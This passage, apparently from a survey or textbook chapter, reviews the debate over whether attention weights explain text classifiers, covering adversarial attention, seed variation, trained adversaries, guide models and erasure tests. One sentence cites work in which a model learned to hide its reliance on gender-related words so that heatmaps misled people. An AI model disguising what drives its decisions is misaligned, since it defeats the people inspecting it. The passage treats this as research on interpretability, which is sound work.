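and the logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.75. Weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 also give a score of 1.1. (A softmax never outputs exactly 0, but it can come as close as one likes.) The table adds the two other arrangements that shuffling can produce.

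| Weights | Score | Probability | TVD from the original | JSD from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 (original) | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0, 0.6 (adversarial) | 1.1 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 (shuffled) | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.10 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 (shuffled) | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.128 | 0.10 |

The adversarial weights differ more from the original weights than the shuffled ones do, and they move the largest weight from the first position to the third, but they do not change the prediction. Shuffling has a median effect of about 0.13. A prediction can therefore depend heavily on the weights in general even though some quite different weights would produce the same prediction.

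With only three positions, the weights can't vary much without changing the score. All the weights that give a score of 1.1 have the form (0.4 + u, u, 0.6 − 2u), where u is the only free number and lies between 0 and 0.3. The first position therefore always gets at least 0.4, and the JSD from the original can't exceed 0.13.

Longer texts leave more room to change the attention weights. A text with T positions has T weights. They must sum to 1, which removes one degree of freedom, and they must reproduce the output score, which removes another. That leaves T − 2 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the prediction. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so it has 177 such directions. Each further class adds one condition, so a classifier with C classes leaves T − C directions.

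Free directions alone do not guarantee a large JSD, since no weight can fall below 0. In a long text, however, two suitable positions are enough. If two positions that originally received little weight contribute 1.5 and 0.7, putting half the weight on each gives the original score of 1.1 and a JSD near its maximum. Such an alternative exists whenever the original score lies between the contributions of two such positions.

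The search is even easier when the model's prediction is confident. The review with "waste" has an output of 0.01, which corresponds to a score of about −4.6. With a tolerance of 0.01, the output can be anything up to 0.02, so the score can be anything below about −3.9. The new weights therefore only have to keep the review clearly negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter give a similar example, a review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". The per-text search moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed above 0.998.

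The same arithmetic fits the exception. Suppose one word in a hospital note contributes 6 towards a diagnosis of diabetes, every other position contributes −2, and the model gives that word a weight of 0.7. The score is 3.6 and the probability is 0.97. To stay within 0.01 of that probability, any alternative set of weights must give that word about 0.66 or more, which limits the JSD to about 0.22. If a note contains no such word and every position contributes −2, the score is −2 whatever the weights are, and the JSD can reach its maximum.

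### The objection that the weights are not free-standing

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that "attention distribution is not a primitive". The model computes its attention weights with a scoring function that it learned together with its other parts. People thought attention might be an explanation because the model had learned which words to attend to, and Jain and Wallace removed that connection by overwriting the weights. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, this produces a degraded model whose behaviour is poor evidence about the original.

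The scoring function restricts which weights are possible. It scores each hidden state with one fixed formula, so two positions with nearly identical hidden states get nearly identical weights. The search for adversarial weights does not apply this restriction, so it may put all the weight on one of the two positions and none on the other. It also does not check whether any parameter setting could produce the weights it finds.

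Their second objection concerns the amount of freedom. With 179 weights and a single output number, they argue, it is no surprise that Jain and Wallace found what they were looking for. Searching anew for each text makes this much worse. A real model has to produce the weights for every text with the same parameters, and parameters that move attention from "waste" to "was" in one review might ruin the predictions for a thousand others. Jain and Wallace showed that adversarial weights exist for individual texts, but they did not exhibit a model that produces them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversarial heatmaps do not count as equally plausible or faithful explanations. (When they later trained adversaries as whole models, they judged the per-text results a considerable exaggeration.)

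Two models that differ only in their random starting parameters may attend to different words. "Attention is not Explanation" also didn't measure how much such models differ, so one can't tell whether a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of, say, 0.4 between the original and replacement weights is unusually large.

Jain replied to the first objection in a blog post, which he and Wiegreffe summarised four years later in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). He agreed that researchers should study the component that computes the weights, but asked why, in that case, they show heatmaps for a handful of examples. A heatmap shows the weights for one text, not the function that computes them, so anyone who presents it as an explanation is already treating the weights as independent of that function.

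I find it useful to separate two claims here.

 

The first claim is that the prediction depends on where the weight lies. Overwriting the weights is the natural way to test this directly, and Jain and Wallace's result weakens the claim for many texts. The second claim is that the trained model gives a word its weight because the word is useful for the task. The experiments leave this open, since they remove the part of the model that chooses the weights.

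The same distinction applies to the film review. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was", the word that receives the weight in the adversarial heatmap, cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that the model still used a specific set of weights, even if others would have led to the same output. The model did average its hidden states with most of the weight on "waste", so the heatmap accurately records that step, but it is a poor guide to what the model would have predicted with different weights. Jain accepted that a prediction can have several valid causes, but he doubted that attention identifies the one the model used. Whether an explanation has to be unique is a separate dispute.

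### How far the results reach

Jain and Wallace concede that they tested only a handful of attention variants and that others might lead to different conclusions. They used additive and scaled dot-product scoring, which gave comparable results, and left out models in which two texts attend to each other. They also left out tasks such as translation, where the output is a whole sequence, arguing that people more often want explanations for classifications. Their discussion is accordingly more careful than their title. They call attention's ability to provide explanations "at best, questionable" and claim that alternative weights often have no effect on the output, which allows for texts where they do.

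The experiments also assume a model with one set of attention weights per text. Jain and Wiegreffe calculate that the 13-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, which has 40 layers with 40 heads each, produces about 160,000 sets for a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Replacing one set would reveal little about the rest. Researchers studying transformers have instead looked at null spaces, changes to the weights that leave even a single head's output unchanged.

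Within these limits, both sides accept much of the result. Wiegreffe and Pinter see value in testing alternative weights. They agree that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, attention does not show how the model gets from input to output. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both research teams had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model.

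Jain and Wallace suggested reporting the largest JSD the search finds as a measure of how reliable a heatmap is. For a long review, this number will often be high because many combinations of hidden states give the same score, so a high value does not show that the model attended to words at random. But it does rule out the usual inference that the prediction would have been different if the weight had been elsewhere. A low value, as in the notes of patients with diabetes, means that the search found no way to move much of the weight without changing the prediction, so the heatmap at least marks positions on which the output depends.

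## Retraining the model: baselines, random seeds and adversarial attention

Jain and Wallace overwrote the attention weights of a trained model, which left open whether any real model would produce the weights they found and how much attention differs between models anyway. Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed both questions by training new models. In a talk about the work, they said that if attention is a faithful explanation, the model should need attention to perform well, it should be hard to change the attention without changing the predictions, and the weights should remain useful outside the model that produced them.

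They ran their tests on six of Jain and Wallace's binary classification datasets, with the same BiLSTM and additive attention. They measured performance by the F1 score on the positive class, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive texts that the model labels positive).

### Uniform weights

The simplest test replaces learned attention with a plain average. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the BiLSTM with every attention weight fixed at 1/T for a text of T words. If a task requires attention, this model should do much worse than the base model, which learns its attention weights.

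| Dataset and task | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital notes: diabetes or not) | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia (hospital notes: chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST (sentiment of single sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
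| AG News (world or business news) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their other tests. Dropping 20 Newsgroups matters for the earlier evidence because it had produced some of the weakest correlations between attention and gradients. They kept SST as a borderline case, although its loss in performance is almost the same as that of 20 Newsgroups.

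A BiLSTM can do without attention because it has another way to emphasise a word. Each position contributes aₜ(θ · hₜ) to the score. If every aₜ is fixed at 1/T, training can still make θ · hₜ large at "waste" and close to zero at "of".

The test therefore shows that some model can do the task without attention, but not that a model trained with attention ignores its attention weights. Testing that requires changing the weights in that particular model, as Jain and Wallace did. Still, a dataset on which attention improves F1 by 0.004 is poorly suited to testing whether attention explains predictions.

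### Random seeds

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a model's initial parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the BiLSTM with eight different seeds and computed the JSD between each model's attention and the base model's on the test texts. These differences arose without an adversary, so they give a baseline for judging the adversarial results.

Attention changed surprisingly little from seed to seed on SST, but it changed a great deal on Diabetes for notes from patients without the disease. The per-text search had also found very different weights for these notes, and Wiegreffe and Pinter considered that finding less impressive because ordinary retraining could have a similar effect. A plausible reason for both results is that when nothing in a note indicates diabetes, no particular position has to receive much weight, so the weights after training depend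 largely on chance.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, studied the same question independently (this is Rishabh Jain, not Wallace's co-author Sarthak Jain). On each of several datasets, they used Jain and Wallace's code to train ten BiLSTMs and ten convolutional networks, which read a text in short windows of words. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one example, two convolutional networks classified a text correctly and with high confidence while attending to completely different words. Diabetes was again the least stable dataset, and SST was among the most stable.

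Part of this analysis compared the top fifth of the words in each text, which is about four words in an SST sentence but about 370 in a Diabetes note. Most of those 370 presumably get almost no weight, so some of the disagreement on long texts is harmless.

Researchers disagree about what this variation shows. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's seed experiment as evidence that attention is unstable and therefore hard to accept as faithful. Madhyastha and Jain likewise hold that the factors behind a well-performing model's decisions should stay roughly the same across seeds. But they also found that gradient importance and LIME varied with the seed in much the same way as attention. The most natural explanation is that the models came to rely on different words, in which case a faithful explanation has to change too. Confirming this would require checking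 that all the methods shift to the same new words. Variation between seeds is a serious problem for anyone who treats a heatmap as a fact about the task, such as which words in hospital notes indicate diabetes, but it is much weaker evidence that the heatmap misdescribes the model it came from.

Seeds also affect performance, which makes some results of the uniform test uncertain. Across Madhyastha and Jain's ten BiLSTMs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points on SST and 1.3 on IMDB, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on SST and 1.9 on IMDB. Uniform weights lowered F1 by 0.9 points on SST and 2.3 on IMDB. The loss on SST could easily be noise, and the loss on IMDB is not far outside the usual range. The losses on Diabetes and Anemia are larger, but those datasets are unbalanced, so accuracy and F1 are harder to compare.

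*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes the corresponding question for transformers as open. It approaches the question by comparing nine versions of a small language model, Pythia-14M, that differ only in their random seeds, to see whether attention heads that help resolve ambiguous words appear at similar times and places in each version.

### Training an adversary

In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for adversarial attention that a real model would produce. They trained a second BiLSTM, the adversary, to reproduce the base model's predictions while attending to different positions. For each text, training minimises the loss

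TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷₐ and αₐ are the adversary's prediction and attention weights, and ŷ_b and α_b are those of the base model. The first term penalises a change in the prediction. The second rewards different attention, and the number λ sets how much that reward counts. Unlike the per-text search by Jain and Wallace, this has to work for all texts with one set of parameters, including test texts that played no part in the training.

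The values of λ look tiny because the KL divergence has no upper limit. Suppose the base model gives a word an attention weight of 0.0001 and the adversary puts all its weight on that word. The KL divergence is then ln 10,000, or about 9.2. With λ = 0.0008, the reward is about 0.007, so shifting the weight lowers the loss only if the prediction changes by less than that.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with many values of λ. For each dataset, the table shows the model with no reward for different attention (λ = 0), the adversary they highlight (the one with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4), and a more extreme adversary (λ = 0.001).

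| Dataset | λ | F1 | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| | 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| Anemia | 0 | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| | 0.001 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 |
| SST | 0 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| | 0.001 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 |
| IMDB | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
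| | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| | 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |

The highlighted adversaries classify the test texts about as well as the base models, so adversarial attention can come from a coherent model. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that this attention is less extreme than what Jain and Wallace found. In the "brilliant and moving performances" review, the trained adversary kept weights above 0.1 on several words, whereas Jain and Wallace's per-text search had put all the weight on one word.

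Changes described as "less extreme" can still be large. In the simplest case, where some weight moves to positions that had none before, a JSD of 0.405 means that 78% of the weight has moved, and the 0.514 on SST means that 89% has. Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight the adversary with the best F1, which makes the possible changes on IMDB look smaller than they are. With λ = 0.001, the JSD rises to 0.615, which corresponds to about 96% of the weight, and F1 falls by only 0.001.

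### Reading the trade-off

Each value of λ gives one adversary, plotted as a point with JSD on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical axis. The points form a curve that shows how much the predictions change as the attention moves away from the original.

If the predictions depend on the original attention, even a modest change to the attention should alter them substantially. This gives a concave curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. If attention is easy to manipulate, the curve is convex, staying low for most of its length and rising only near the maximum JSD.

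The IMDB results form a convex curve. As the JSD increases from 0.043 to 0.405, the average TVD increases by only 0.003. It increases by another 0.008 as the JSD reaches 0.615, and by 0.016 more as the JSD reaches 0.691, which is practically its maximum. Most of the curves have this shape, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it lends support to the claim that attention is easily manipulable. They disagree with Jain and Wallace about the extent. The per-text search lies well below the curve because it produced equally different weights with a lower TVD than any trained adversary did.

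By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe had described a second way to read these graphs that does not depend on the shape of the curve. On this reading, even a curve that rises quickly would not support attention as a faithful explanation, because the differences in prediction are small along the whole vertical axis and attention varies a lot between seeds. One might read the IMDB results this way, since even an adversary whose attention barely overlaps with the base model's has an average TVD of only 0.038.

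However, a mean TVD of 0.014 could come from small shifts in every review or from big changes in a few. The average is particularly misleading on Diabetes, because only 319 of the 1,614 test notes belong to patients with the disease. The adversary with λ = 0.001 has a TVD of 0.051, but its F1 is 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the base model. The curve that Wiegreffe and Pinter drew for the notes of diabetic patients alone was nearly concave, so the exception that Jain and Wallace found for these notes still holds under the different method.

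SST is an outlier in the other direction. A model with uniform weights lies below the curve, so it is a better adversary than the models trained to be adversaries. Training evidently missed some of the best solutions, so the curve overstates how much the predictions must change when the attention changes. The trade-off on SST also isn't smooth. Raising λ by 1%, from 0.00052 to 0.000525, increases the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514. Wiegreffe and Pinter also chose the best training epoch for the SST adversaries by their loss on the test set, which makes those results look slightly better than they should.

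Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, suggested a connection between the adversaries and the uniform test. They proposed that models may depend on attention to different degrees, and that good adversaries should be harder to find the more a model depends on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's figures roughly fit this. On SST and IMDB, where uniform weights lower performance only slightly, raising the JSD to about 0.62 adds 0.006 and 0.011 to the TVD of the λ = 0 model. On Diabetes a JSD of 0.646 adds 0.039, and on Anemia a JSD of 0.666 adds 0.060. However, uniform weights lower performance more on Diabetes than on Anemia, so the proposal predicts the larger increase on Diabetes, and four datasets are too few to establish the pattern.

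It is less clear what a trained adversary proves about the base model. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, but the trained adversary has its own encoder, which can carry information about "waste" to the hidden state at "of". The adversary can then attend to "of". Its heatmap would mislead a reader about the words, but the base model might still rely on "waste", as its own heatmap suggests. The λ = 0 models offer some reassurance, because they were trained only to match the base model's predictions and their attention still ended up close to the base model's, with an average JSD below 0.1.

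The adversarial model shows that good predictions do not guarantee that attention falls on the words that matter, since two models can perform equally well with almost disjoint heatmaps. This is most worrying when the person reading the heatmap did not train the model. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2019) showed that a model can learn to put little attention on words it relies on, and that the resulting heatmaps misled people about whether a biased model used gender.

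### Attention weights as a guide for another model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test asks whether the weights are useful to a model that cannot mix information between words. They removed the BiLSTM and the attention component and put a small layer in their place, which transforms each word vector separately. The rest of the model averages the results with weights that the experimenters supply:

c = Σₜ aₜ tanh(Wxₜ + b)

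Training adjusts W, b and the classifier, while the weights aₜ for each text stay frozen during training and testing. If the supplied weights put 0.83 on "waste", the classifier mostly receives a transformed version of that word's vector. With 0.83 on "of" instead, it receives almost no information that distinguishes a good review from a bad one.

The table gives the simple model's F1 when it uses uniform weights, weights it learned itself, weights from the base BiLSTM, and weights from the adversaries with λ = 0.001.

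| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple model performs better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learns itself, and better with those than with uniform weights. With the BiLSTM's weights, it even outperforms a BiLSTM with uniform attention, for example scoring 0.905 against 0.879 on IMDB. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence against the view that trained attention is arbitrary. Since the weights help a model that processes each word separately, they must contain some information about which words matter for the task.

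The adversarial weights usually do badly. The IMDB adversary has an F1 of 0.905, but the simple model scores only 0.700 with its weights. On SST, the simple model scores 0.592 with adversarial weights, below the 0.67 from labeling every sentence positive. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that adversarial attention loses something about the data that ordinary attention captures, and Chaszczewicz similarly takes the low scores as a sign that the adversarial weights encode less information. Both conclusions apply to the more extreme adversaries, with λ = 0.001. The highlighted adversaries, whose attention is less extreme on all four datasets, might have been more informative.

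Anemia is the exception, with 0.932 for the adversarial weights and 0.931 for the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this is because most Anemia notes are positive, and positive notes tend to contain a few indicative words that an adversary can't easily avoid. As a result, the adversary stayed closer to the base model, with a JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

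The first reason explains only why all the Anemia scores are high. Calling every note positive already gives an F1 of 0.78, but that applies equally to uniform weights, and the adversary still beats them by 0.059. The second reason is more convincing given the length of the notes. In the simplest case, a JSD of 0.58 leaves about 6% of the weight where the base model had it. In a note of 2,188 words, the Anemia average, uniform weights give each word less than 0.05%. If the remaining 6% falls on one informative word, that word gets about 130 times its uniform weight. This may also be why the Diabetes adversary is a better guide (0.503) than uniform weights (0.404). That result is hard to reconcile with Wiegreffe and Pinter's remark that adversarial weights are usually useless as guides.

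The guide test supports a weaker conclusion than faithfulness. Suppose someone used a dictionary of emotional words to give each review weights that highlight "waste", "awful" and "brilliant". These weights would probably guide the simple model very well, but they could not be a faithful account of a neural network because they didn't come from one. Conversely, the adversary's weights may correctly identify the hidden states its classifier relies on, yet be useless to a model that receives only the words at those positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter claim only that useful weights fulfil "a certain sense of explainability", and they describe the importance the weights encode as independent of the model.

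Even when the weights are useful, the reason may be misleading. The BiLSTM computes its attention after processing the whole text, so the pattern of weights can itself reveal the answer. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, demonstrated this with film reviews from IMDB. They added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review and let a model attend only to these tokens and the review's first five words, although the scoring function had access to the whole review. In one version, the model summed the weighted word vectors and classified the result, much as the guided model does.

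Most of the attention went to the meaningless tokens, with 68% on "A" in positive reviews and 93% on "B", "C" and "D" in negative reviews. If attention marked informative words, these tokens should have received very little of it. The part of the model after the attention layer could recognise a positive review from the weight on "A". Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut.

Their experiment does not involve the guide test, and it gives the model an unusual incentive to pass on the answer, because five words often aren't enough to judge a review. So it doesn't show that ordinary BiLSTMs do this. But the guided model could use the same shortcut, since its frozen weights come from a network that has already processed the full text. Some of the advantage of the BiLSTM's weights could therefore come from carrying its prediction rather than from picking out informative words. Other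 researchers do not appear to have repeated the guide test with a control that separates these two effects.

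## Removing attended positions and watching the decision

A retrained adversary has its own encoder, so its attention is weak evidence about which positions the original model relies on. Serrano and Smith left the trained model unchanged, removed the positions with the most attention and recorded whether the decision changed. If attention weights rank positions by importance, removing the top few should often change the decision.

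### How erasure works

The model first processes the text as usual. The experimenters then set the weights of a chosen set R of positions to zero, divide the remaining weights by their sum, and run only the classification layer again, on the new average

c′ = Σₜ∉R aₜhₜ / Σₜ∉R aₜ

In "a waste of time", with weights of 0.04, 0.83, 0.02 and 0.11, erasing "waste" leaves the other three words with about 0.24, 0.12 and 0.65. Without the division their weights would sum to only 0.17, and the average would shrink towards zero in a way that never happens during training. Serrano and Smith feared that the classifier's response to such a vector would be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. (In a linear classifier without constant terms, the division multiplies every class's score by the same number. It then changes the probabilities but not which class comes first.)

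Erasing a position sets its attention weight to zero after the encoder has processed every word, so the hidden state at "time" may still contain information about "waste" even when the position of "waste" is erased. The test is therefore easier to pass than one that required attention to explain the whole model, and Serrano and Smith call it the lowest standard one might expect attention to meet. This makes a failure hard to excuse, but a pass would not justify using a heatmap over words as an explanation.

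Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict which of five or ten ratings accompanied a review from IMDB, Amazon or Yelp. Half of the models have a single attention layer over all the words. The other half are hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and a second that combines the sentence vectors. They trained one model for each combination of dataset, architecture and encoder (recurrent, convolutional or none), 24 in all. They erased weights only in the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical models they removed whole sentences.

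### Erasing one position

The simplest version of the test erases the position with the most attention, separately erases another position picked at random, and compares the effects. The table gives the results for the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, as percentages of test texts.

| Dataset | Average sentences per text | Only the top sentence flips the decision | Only the random sentence flips it | Both do | Neither does |
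|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures flips the decision, it is the top sentence's 3 to 9 times as often as the random sentence's. The difference is larger in models that attend to individual words. On IMDB, with a recurrent encoder, only the top word's erasure flipped the decision in 14.5% of reviews, and only the random word's did in 0.1%. But this is a weak test, because a random word in a review of about 400 words has almost no attention weight.

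Serrano and Smith also measured the JSD between the original prediction and the prediction after each erasure, which detects changes too small to flip the decision. Erasing the top position nearly always had a larger effect than erasing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two positions had nearly equal attention weights. But even when the top position had 0.4 more weight than the random one, the two effects were often almost equal.

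The two-class model from the first section makes it clear how this can happen. Erasing a single position i changes the score by

θ · c′ − θ · c = [aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ)] (θ · c − θ · hᵢ)

The attention weight determines the first factor. The second is the difference between the text's average score and θ · hᵢ, the score the classifier gets from position i. If θ · hᵢ equals the average, erasing the sentence at position i has no effect, even if it has half of all the attention, because the remaining sentences average to the same score.

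Serrano and Smith were startled that erasing the top sentence so seldom changed the decision, given that most texts had ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over a text, so that any one of several sentences would identify a question as about sport. Their appendix supports this. They repeated the test, choosing the top position by the gradient of the model's confidence with respect to each attention weight, and then by that gradient multiplied by the weight. The next table shows how often erasing the top position flipped the decision in the models with a recurrent encoder, regardless of whether the random erasure also flipped it.

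| Dataset | Sentences: attention | Sentences: gradient | Sentences: gradient × attention | Words: attention | Words: gradient | Words: gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 9.5% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 14.6% | 11.0% | 18.5% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 15.1% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 13.0% | 14.0% | 8.3% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

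No method flips more than about a fifth of these decisions by erasing one position. The high share of texts whose decision doesn't change therefore mostly reflects the models, rather than a failure of attention to find the right position. Multiplying attention by the gradient helped in all 24 models. The gradient alone found fewer single-position flips than attention in 14 of them, presumably because it can favour a position whose attention weight is too small for its removal to matter.

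### Erasing from the top down

To test the whole ranking, Serrano and Smith erased positions one at a time from the top until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few erasures. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of positions whose removal flips the decision, but finding that set can mean trying every combination, and even 20 sentences have more than a million. Serrano and Smith instead compared four orders of removal: attention, random, gradient, and gradient times attention. If another order flips the decision with fewer erasures, the set erased in attention order was not the smallest.

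An invented example shows how the orders can differ. A two-class model gives a five-sentence review a score of 0.75, which means favourable.

| Sentence | Attention weight aₜ | θ · hₜ | Contribution aₜ(θ · hₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.4 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −4 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |

The decision flips as soon as the remaining contributions sum to less than zero. Erasing sentences in order of attention flips it after three erasures (sentences 1, 2 and 3), though the first two raise the probability of "favourable" from 0.68 to 0.86. The gradient here is proportional to θ · hₜ, so ordering by gradient puts sentences 5 and 3 first and flips the decision after two erasures, while ordering by gradient times attention puts sentence 3 first and flips it after one.

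In the real models, erasing positions in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than erasing them in random order, but it was much less effective than the two orders that use the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it was slower. Ordering by gradient times attention usually took slightly fewer erasures than ordering by the gradient alone. The orders also differed near the top, not just among positions with negligible weight. In most models, the gradient-based orders often flipped the decision after erasing about 0.25 less of the total attention than the attention order did.

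The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention, because the gradient has a sign. Both gradient-based orders begin with positions that support the predicted class, whereas the attention order may begin with positions that oppose it, like sentence 2 in the example, and erasing those makes a flip less likely. Serrano and Smith concede that a position could instead count as important if it pushes the output towards any class. Their test can't show how much of attention's deficit would remain under that definition. Testing an order that used attention weights but skipped the opposing positions would have helped to answer this.

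Gradient times attention has a further advantage in the two-class model, where it equals each position's contribution up to a constant factor. Erasing the largest contributions first always gives the smallest set of positions that flips the decision. The experiment therefore compares attention with a ranking close to the best possible one, which makes attention's worse result less surprising.

### Late flips and unfamiliar averages

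Whatever the order of removal, many decisions flipped only after a large share of the positions had been removed. For some combinations of model and order, the median share was at or very near 100%. Serrano and Smith had not expected this in models that attend to hundreds of words, because a softmax typically gives most of the weight to a few. They concluded that the highly weighted words were often not the reason for the decision.

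Late flips alone don't support that conclusion. If every position in a review contributes to the same class, the average of the remaining positions favours that class however many are removed, so even a perfect ranking would not flip the decision. When no positions were left, the experimenters gave the classifier a vector of zeros, for which it always outputs the same default class, so a flip at that point depends only on the default class. They excluded texts that never flipped, because the model had assigned them the default class from the start. Only the comparison between removal orders is evidence about attention. Flips came sooner in models whose encoders mix less information between positions, which also suggests that the delay comes largely from the hidden states.

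Late flips matter more for how useful an explanation is to a reader. Serrano and Smith point out that if a decision depends on hundreds of words together, a list of those words helps little, even if it is the shortest correct list.

Bastings and Filippova's caution about deleting words, that the damaged input may be unlike the training data, also applies to erasing attended positions. Serrano and Smith's design avoids part of this problem because the hidden states come from a complete text and the rescaled result is still a weighted average of them. But after the 90% of positions with the most attention are removed, the classifier receives an average of the hidden states that the model had weighted least, which it may never have had to classify in training. Early decision flips are therefore better evidence than late ones. The problem affects the single-position results least, and those are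 also the results most favourable to attention.

### Whether anyone can change attention alone

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) object to all interventions on attention. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, on which a causal explanation must show what would have happened if the cause had been different. An experimenter establishes this by changing the supposed cause and observing the effect. The change must be surgical, meaning that it leaves the other relevant variables as they were. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, measuring the direct effect requires holding B fixed.

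Grimsley and colleagues accept that Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, argue in this way, but they deny that changing attention weights can be surgical. The weights depend on everything the earlier layers compute, so in their view the relevant variable is attention together with those layers. They regard Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about cutting attention off from the rest of the model as an implicit version of the same point. Without surgical interventions, they argue, no one can establish a causal link between attention and the output, so attention fails as a causal explanation by definition. They advise researchers to look for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones, or ones that show why the differences between two systems don't matter.

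The best reply is that these experiments do hold the right things fixed. An erasure changes the weights and leaves every hidden state unchanged, so any later change is due to the weights. The weights normally depend on the hidden states, but the experimenter overrides that dependence, just as a doctor in a clinical trial overrides the patient's usual reasons for taking a drug. Grimsley and colleagues also describe a case in which a variable D affects H only through intermediate variables, and say that surgical intervention is impossible because holding those variables fixed would block the effect. But measuring the total effect of D does not require holding them fixed. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, a trial can show that it prevents them only if blood pressure is allowed to change.

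Neural networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because a researcher can read and overwrite every number in them. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* starts from the principle that isolating a causal factor requires systematically varying components of the model. Its central technique, the interchange intervention, replaces an internal value with the one the model computed for a different input. This reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the model itself produced each inserted value.

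The objection does limit what such an experiment can show. Erasing "waste" at the attention layer measures the effect of its attention weight, given these hidden states. It doesn't measure the effect of the word itself, which may have influenced all the other hidden states, or show which weights the model could have produced on its own. But the argument also applies to attention's critics. If interventions on attention prove nothing about causes, Jain and Wallace's and Serrano and Smith's results are no evidence that attention fails to explain.

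*Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar worry about work on language models. It questions statements such as that an attention head causes a model to be truthful, because it is unclear what intervention would test them. The difficulty there is with the term "truthful", whereas setting a weight to zero and counting flips among ten classes are both well-defined procedures.

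### Redirecting attention in language models

Serrano and Smith doubted that decision flips would be informative for a language model, because it chooses among so many possible next tokens that almost any change might alter its top choice. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, July 2026) therefore shifts attention without removing anything and measures the effects on a continuous scale. It tests GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of LLaMA-3.2, all small by current standards, with at most 3.2 billion parameters.

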